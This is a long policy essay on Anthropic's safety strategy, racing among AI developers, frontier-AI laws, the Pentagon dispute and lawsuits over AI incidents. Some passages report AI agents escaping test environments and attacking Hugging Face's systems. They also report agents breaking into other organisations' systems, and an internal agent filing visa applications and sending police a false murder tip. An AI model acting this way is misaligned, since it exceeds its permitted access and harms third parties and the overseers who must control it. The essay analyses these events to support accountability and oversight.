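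Under such clauses, each company in a race to the top has a reason to stay careful while the others do, but if one relaxes, the others may relax too without any of them breaking its own policy. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause was a step in that direction, and The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) counted it among the most dramatic policy shifts the industry had seen. Anthropic's new promise to match a rival's better safeguards could raise standards, but only if a rival adopts such safeguards first.

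One of the more convincing endorsements comes from a critic, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The effect is probably real but fairly small, and it is easier to find in what companies publish than in what they give up.

### Did the founders speed up the race?

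The charge of acceleration covers work done before Anthropic existed. Amodei and several of his future co-founders worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws at OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei also helped invent a method for training AI on people's preferences, which OpenAI later used to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

*Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, describes an argument inside OpenAI after GPT-2. Amodei argued that the company should respond to the possible dangers of larger models by building them as fast as possible and delaying their release, rather than by holding back. This would give it a lead and time to work on safety. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand specialised chips at once, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

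OpenAI then published the method and sold access to the model. According to Hao, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and researchers at Google and Meta to ask for the same. Executives at those two companies mostly refused until ChatGPT appeared. She concludes that no other company or investor would have spent so much on scaling at that time.

The founders argue that somebody else would have done it, because Google had invented the type of network that GPT uses, computing power was getting cheaper, and anyone could have found the results. Amodei's own recollections weaken this defence. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could not overemphasise how unlikely the scaling hypothesis seemed at the time, and that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not accept it. If so few believed it, the rest of the field would probably have reached the same results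 later.

No one knows how much later powerful AI would have arrived. A delay of two or three years would not have prevented it, but might have given researchers more time to make it safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why that time matters, using a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research extends the range of abilities that a developer can handle safely, while other research advances the abilities its models actually have. AI is safe as long as the models' abilities stay within that range. A developer that races advances those abilities faster and has less time for the safety work that was supposed to justify racing, including tests of whether the abilities are still within the range.

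Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offers a partial reply. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models show many of those problems, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, developers do little harm by reaching this stage early if they then slow down.

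That argument is reasonable, but it works only if developers stay at the useful stage for a long time. In CA23's view, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment, and that lead will probably be less than a month. Anthropic's November delay to training is far shorter than a year or two.

Anthropic has also advanced the frontier. It held back its first chatbot in 2022 partly to avoid starting a race, but its later models competed for the lead. When it advertised Claude 3 in 2024 as better than its competitors, a participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* replied to critics that a slight advantage, a year after GPT-4, hardly accelerated anything. Another answered that the perception of being ahead can matter more than actually being ahead. By the autumn of 2026, the company's defenders could no longer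 argue that its advantage was slight, given METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

This history does not settle whether Anthropic reduces risk today, since the years lost before 2021 are gone whether or not the company closes. It does matter for how far to trust the company's judgement. The plan at OpenAI was also to get ahead first and use the lead for safety, but when OpenAI got ahead, the lead went into a race instead.

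### Joining despite doubts

Carlsmith had studied the risks of advanced AI for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he decided to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that decision and is harsher about Anthropic than many of its critics are.

He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the current plan is to get lucky or get AI systems to solve the problem. He does not think the benefits justify the risk. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose it, and that a wiser and better coordinated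 world would not allow Anthropic to try.

Carlsmith rejects the part of Amodei's case that rests on benefits and keeps only the first premise, arguing that the one viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else otherwise will. He also distinguishes what the world should allow from what one company should do in a world that does allow it, two questions that critics often treat as one. He feels worse about the field without Anthropic than with it, because he considers the company unusually likely to share evidence of danger, support suitable regulation and set good examples. He thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

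Even that isn't decisive for Carlsmith, who argues that one person's work at a company can do good even if the company as a whole does harm. This is plausible for someone who finds dangerous flaws, but less so for someone whose reputation helps the company recruit. Carlsmith himself worries about helping the company recruit in this way, and he published his criticisms partly so that nobody would mistake his move for a full endorsement.

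He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Forum readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked what would have to happen first. One quoted Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky had said he would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would decide based on whether a pause would make governments and rivals act or just make them laugh. That is politically sensible, but the clear case might come too late, and a company can nearly always persuade itself that a pause would achieve nothing.

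Money makes the judgement harder. Another reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to assess. He agreed that there was a conflict of interest, especially for the leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He said he would take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and would keep the question open.

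Other insiders have concluded the opposite. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accepted that people there understand the stakes better than people at OpenAI. But he saw their belief that nobody else will act responsibly as a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic for METR, blames competition more than the company. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier developer spend too little on safety.

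Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, compares such choices to what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice", which mean leaving an institution you think is going wrong or trying to change it from within. Carlsmith chose voice, with unusual freedom, since Anthropic agreed that he could write publicly without its approval on anything except his work there. Coxon and Benton can now criticise the whole industry, but they no longer help decide how Anthropic trains its models.

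### Those who think nobody should build it

Some people reject the conclusion even if the calculation favours the careful firm. Suppose several factories are poisoning a river, and a new, cleaner one would take business from them and reduce the total pollution. The villagers downstream could still object that they never agreed to drink the new factory's waste, and that the harm done by the other factories does not give the new owner permission to add his own. On this view, someone who exposes every living person to a risk of death needs their consent, or at least some public authority for it, even if doing so lowers the total risk.

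The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from October 2025, applies this idea to AI by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Carlsmith had not signed because he was unsure what kind of public support a safe technology should need. He still favours the right kind of global ban until developers understand far better how to build superintelligence safely.

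Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), criticises Anthropic on its own terms. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he admits to having no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that whoever takes on that task also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. (A similar complaint, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, is behind the statement announced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).)

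A defender of the founding argument can't easily dismiss this, because developers partly control whether the first premise is true. Somebody else will build AI if nobody stops them, and the companies with the most money and expertise have a large influence on whether anybody does. A company that cites the race as its reason for building should therefore be working hard to end the race. Williams and Freund made much the same point when they wrote that Anthropic had done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for.

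Anthropic's standard answer is that slowing down can backfire. In *When AI Builds Itself*, its essay on AI that improves itself, it warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up. A reader discussing the essay asked which developers it meant. If they are Chinese companies or ones that reject safety work altogether, an agreement among the leading American companies would not be enough. If they are mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the excuse has become weaker, because Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all said they supported slowing down soon after Amodei proposed it in September.

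Each AI company leader can say, probably truthfully, that he would slow down much more if the others did. Amodei notes that some useful forms of cooperation between the companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Capability restraint, Carlsmith's term for holding AI development back until safety research catches up, also needs somebody who can enforce it on every developer, including those who never agreed to it.

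## What happens when governments and courts make the judgement?

Only a government can impose rules on a developer that has not agreed to any. California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary safety frameworks into law. The US government has punished Anthropic for one decision and reversed another, and California has taken OpenAI to court. In each case, someone outside the company judges whether it acted well and can penalize it if it did not.

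### From published promises to legal duties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law, the first in the United States on the safety of frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model they release, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that only their own staff use. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

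The company must also follow the safety framework it has published. Breaking a framework used to bring a company embarrassment, but California's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but came out weaker than its sponsors intended. State lawmakers passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes after lobbying by technology companies (*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The final text of March 2026 cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). It also omits the outside audits that an earlier draft required (MultiState's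 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it is creating an office to oversee developers inside the department that regulates its banks and insurers.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and carries far larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risk, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies may sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

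| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk; the full versions go to the AI Office |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
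| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody may be about to die | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion, over a thousand times the Californian penalty for one violation. Such a company could treat an American fine as a minor expense, though it would care more about a public finding that it had lied.

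#### What the developer still decides

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own capability thresholds and decides how much risk is acceptable. No California official has to approve a model before its release. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent this.

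A company can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, so breaking the scaling policy may not break the law. The California Legislature seems to have known how much it was leaving to companies. It wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

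The European code gives developers less discretion because it names four dangers that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyber attacks or manipulation, so the code requires more of the company on these two dangers than its own policy does. But signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can question.

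Both American laws and the European one use the amount of computation to decide which models they cover. Officials can measure it, and a developer knows it before training begins. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that computation is only a rough screen. A company can plan its training to stay just under the threshold, more efficient methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and a little further training can give a model new abilities without pushing it over the threshold.

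### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The federal government has no comparable statute, but in 2026 it began to decide when companies could release their frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes this as licensing in practice. When the article appeared in October on Lawfare, a site about national security law, the government had still not published the framework it was using. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with a foreign government.

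By the time this system took shape, the government and Anthropic had already fallen out over how the military could use Claude, which was running on the Pentagon's classified systems under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they intended neither excluded use, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, and to the risk that a company would withdraw its consent during one.

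Dario Amodei refused in late February. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. His June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains the second worry. A government can already legally collect more information about its citizens than any staff could read. An AI system could read it all and infer the most private details of everyone's life. He also wrote that an army of automated drones might obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would refuse.

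President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage or spy on American systems. The label can prevent other military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems. It accepted the wording about lawful purposes and said that its contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

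Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation the Pentagon had made under a different statute. Later in the summer the administration was still trying in court to have the label upheld, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

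The Pentagon had a serious argument that radical responsibility puts private judgement above public judgement if it lets a company overrule elected leaders on matters of war. Voters can remove a government and Congress can investigate the armed forces, but neither can dismiss Amodei. However, Anthropic was declining to sell a service, as any supplier may, and the Pentagon quickly bought from another company. Ending the contract would have fully met the Pentagon's objection. The label went well beyond that by threatening Anthropic's business with other companies.

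### The June withdrawal and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their strongest models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. A legal analysis at Just Security explained that the order could not have created such a requirement, because it relied on no existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one.

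Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, which had been on public sale for three days, and to Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved users. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

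The government seems to have acted on a report from Amazon that somebody had found a way round the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and was one of the first companies to use Mythos for defence, so it was unlikely to spread a malicious rumour. Anthropic had said in early June that a model of this class needed very robust safeguards before general release. An official who believed a report that such safeguards had failed would find it hard to defend waiting for a committee. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepted that the restriction might have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

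The government's method is harder to defend. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started to rely on the model. The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. A Harvard Law Review essay on executive power questions whether this covers a chatbot, since the answers a user might obtain do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

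The Pentagon dispute made people suspect another motive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Nobody has proved this, but the government cannot easily disprove it without a published standard.

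The next model affected was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, announced on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this bad news and said that OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The limit was formally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to it just after seeing the government take a competitor's best products off the market. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such restrictions could also harm the United States by slowing American companies and helping Chinese ones sell competing models.

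The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and has refused to publish it. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered Anthropic and the other frontier developers to disclose all such incidents at once and to help anyone their agents had affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, considers this the closest the administration had come to an outright mandate.

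California's published law leaves release decisions to companies, whereas the federal government makes those decisions itself, using criteria it has not disclosed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned in the spring that even a well-meant checkpoint would become a political tool for whoever was in power (James Madison Institute). It preferred that companies voluntarily show new models to the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks before release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to reverse the decision. This would work better than a voluntary system when a company refuses to cooperate, and would give a company with enemies in the White House a way to appeal.

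### California sues OpenAI

A lawsuit over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most important test so far of whether a court will judge how a developer conducts its research. OpenAI was testing the abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

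The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", not a case of machines unexpectedly going rogue. It argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed their usual safeguards for the experiment, and ran them in a flawed environment without enough supervision. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI also allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court.

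OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since. His reply is relevant to what a judge should order, but it is a weak defence. If all the laboratories lose control of their agents, the danger to everyone else is greater, and each laboratory has had more warning.

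The complaint's title page cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53. One reason for using these older laws may be that SB 53 defines reportable incidents mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, whereas the agents in this case damaged computer systems. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a safe road or clean water. If a judge agrees that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, the court can order the company to change how it works. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profit it made from the practices he objects to.

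The unfair competition claim is based on OpenAI's own assurances. The company had told the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and Bonta argues that this was deceptive. A developer's declaration of responsibility can therefore have legal consequences, but only if it is specific enough to be false. A general statement about caring for humanity is almost impossible to disprove in court, unlike a statement that somebody watches every test. Because companies can be punished for broken assurances in such cases, a cautious lawyer also has a reason to advise them to promise less.

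#### Federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is taking a similar approach. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has made no finding against either company. It can act against unfair as well as deceptive practices, so it could in principle object to careless testing even if a company had promised nothing.

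Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission intends to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies may have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. If those lawyers are right, the largest fines in the field do not apply to the testing stage, when these accidents happened.

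### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Most people who want compensation for an accident must prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that isolating a test system properly would cost a developer $2 million and remove a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so the developer is negligent if it saves the $2 million. If isolation cost $20 million, the developer could lawfully do without it, and the victims would have to bear the loss when the accident happened.

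Under strict liability the developer pays in both cases. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must compensate anyone it hurts, however strong the cage was. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman personally, filed on 1 June over harm to users of ChatGPT, includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product as the most consequential. American courts have long held manufacturers strictly liable for many product defects but seldom apply that rule to services, so much depends on whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

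There are good arguments for strict liability in AI. To decide a negligence case, a court has to work out what reasonable care would have been, but the developer has most of the information and there are few settled customs to compare its conduct with. Under strict liability, the court does not have to define reasonable care, and the developer, which knows most about the possible precautions, decides which to take. Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. In the $20 million example, the negligence rule gives the developer no reason to ask whether the test was worth running at all, but it would ask if it had to pay for every accident. It also seems fairer for OpenAI to pay, since it chose the risk, than for Hugging Face, which had no part in the experiment and gained nothing from it.

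Kahn objects that strict liability might not work, might discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that publishes its weights cannot supervise what strangers do with them and could never calculate what it might owe. A developer that must pay for a hospital's or a law firm's mistakes with its model may prefer to offer medical or legal services itself, where it controls how to use the model.

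For the worst harms, liability is limited mainly by how much a company can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, more than eleven times Anthropic's stock market value at the end of November. A company held liable for even a tenth of that would go bankrupt, so the threat of larger damages adds little to its caution. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, which is very difficult when a criminal could have used any of five models.

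Strict liability is best suited to accidents in a developer's own testing, because the developer controls the test, the harm doesn't depend on someone else's crime, and the damage is usually small enough to pay for. It is much less suitable for preventing a pandemic, where only a decision before release can help.

### What developers ask of governments

Amodei asked for such a decision in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have added paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore supported laws requiring disclosure, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. He said the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules, and took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as a model.

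Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outsider would have to test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers:

- cyber attacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, but only for these four dangers, and the law would have to guard against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. A company that had made a similar case in public about ten days earlier might have expected to welcome the government's intervention in June, but the Commerce Department's order had none of these protections. *Policy on the AI Exponential* is best read as describing what a legitimate intervention would need.

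Employees also pressed for a slower pace. In July, staff at AI companies issued a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei used almost the same title. The complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees of the company, who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to irreversible loss of control very soon. Such warnings carry some weight because the signatories usually own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

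In September Amodei wrote that he had become convinced companies must slow how fast they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He called for embedded evaluators and asked democratic governments to work with the industry to control the pace. He also wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The last two aims partly conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate with a country trying to hold it back. He has since praised the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

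His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. According to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would extend Anthropic's own 14-day wait to every frontier developer and lengthen it to 60 to 90 days. A company that waited on its own for three months would fall behind, so the difference is consistent with his view that only law can solve the problem. So far, though, Anthropic has accepted less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants for every developer.

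OpenAI's requests have changed more over the years. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and OpenAI was asking for federal rules that would override state rules. In September 2026 he responded favourably to Amodei's plan. An OpenAI spokesperson has since called for strong and practical standards for the whole industry, but did not commit the company in that statement to supporting any particular power to stop a release.

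### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering. The argument is that a company frightens the public, helps to write expensive rules, and benefits because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. If an audit costs $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of a company's revenue of $500 million, but 0.02 per cent of a revenue of $50 billion.

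In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a rule that slows everybody equally keeps the leader in front. Conservative commentators have been no more supportive. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

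Anthropic's best reply is to point to the rules it asks for. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and the June proposal covers only models above a computation threshold. A start-up that builds an application on another company's model would have few or no obligations. A government veto would also bind the leading developers first. If the waiting period applied only to frontier models, the leading company would lose the most, because its followers could use the time to catch up. Karpf's objection to self-policing applies much more to a voluntary agreement among companies than to an outside test with a government veto.

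The danger remains, and it may come from the regulator's dependence on the industry's knowledge. The FAA, which Amodei uses as an analogy, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private testers whom developers choose and pay could become dependent in the same way. Paying testers from a public fund, or having a regulator assign them, would reduce this risk more than any assurance about a developer's motives.

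#### The lobbying record

Anthropic has mostly supported the kind of regulation it now asks for, but it was more hesitant when a stricter law could have passed. In 2024 California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer over unreasonable risks before a catastrophe. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove much of that power. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Two years later it asked for government power to block a release. Amodei's explanation, that the dangers were too unclear in 2024 for precise rules, is reasonable, but Anthropic still helped to weaken a power to act early and only later decided that governments needed one.

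The company has been more consistent since then. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, and Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047. While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or made similar agreements with the federal government. It later supported the RAISE Act, after Hochul had negotiated the weaker version. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Google signed the European code but complained that the rules could slow AI in Europe.

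Political donations show a similar difference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, although he gave the money personally. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This makes the charge of insincerity less plausible, because the money supported rules that would bind Anthropic itself. But it also gives the company more influence over who writes those rules, which is what worries people concerned about regulatory capture.

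## Why do critics say a developer's own sense of responsibility is not enough?

Even with the new laws and lawsuits, a frontier developer still largely decides for itself what to build, how fast, and how much danger to accept. Many critics think that a sincere sense of responsibility does not qualify a company to make these decisions alone. They agree on little else. Some want Anthropic to stop its most advanced work, some want it to attend to the people AI is hurting now, and others want it to worry less and release more.

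### Who chose the people who decide?

In November 2025, on CBS's 60 Minutes, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman to make decisions that could affect everybody. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize control. They run the data centres, train the models, know best how to use them and, in some cases, talk to many millions of people every day.

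Altman had made a similar admission in June 2023. He told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later but had to reinstate him within a week.

One objection from political philosophy would remain even if better people were in charge. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes and the slave cannot stop him. On this view, people with power must answer to those subject to it, however gently they use it. The objection would apply to Anthropic even if it assessed every risk correctly, because a farmer in Kenya who might die in an engineered epidemic had no part in the assessment and cannot contest it.

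The farmer cannot rely on what the company publishes either. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an admission from Amodei's September essay about Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". She complains that Amodei wants more time to understand his models but never says to whom he would explain them.

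Amodei can reply that if Anthropic closed tomorrow, the decisions would fall to Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who are also unelected, and not to the public. Unelected people impose risks in other industries too. Few people think a car maker seizes power when it chooses how strong to make a door, because it works within rules that a legislature made and can change. If AI has too few of these, governments are mainly at fault, and Anthropic has asked them for more rules.

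That answers the charge that Anthropic wants to rule alone. But Anthropic is not yet bound by the rules it asks for, and it has kept building in the meantime. The comparison with cars also fails internationally, because an American statute would give Americans a say but leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries.

A treaty would reach further, and the British politician Darren Jones has called for one on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He wrote that people's fears range from the end of humanity to marketing hype before AI companies sell shares, and that "Either way, governments must now step in". This is a good argument because it supports public control without having to settle how dangerous AI is. If the danger is real, private companies should not be the only judges of it, and if it is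 hype, they are misleading investors and voters.

City AM cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Even so, one of the most capable public testing bodies in the world depends on a company's goodwill for access to models before release.

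One defence of Anthropic's strategy makes the legitimacy problem worse. CA23, who reconstructs the strategy from the company's behaviour, lists as one argument for it that people today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power itself. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

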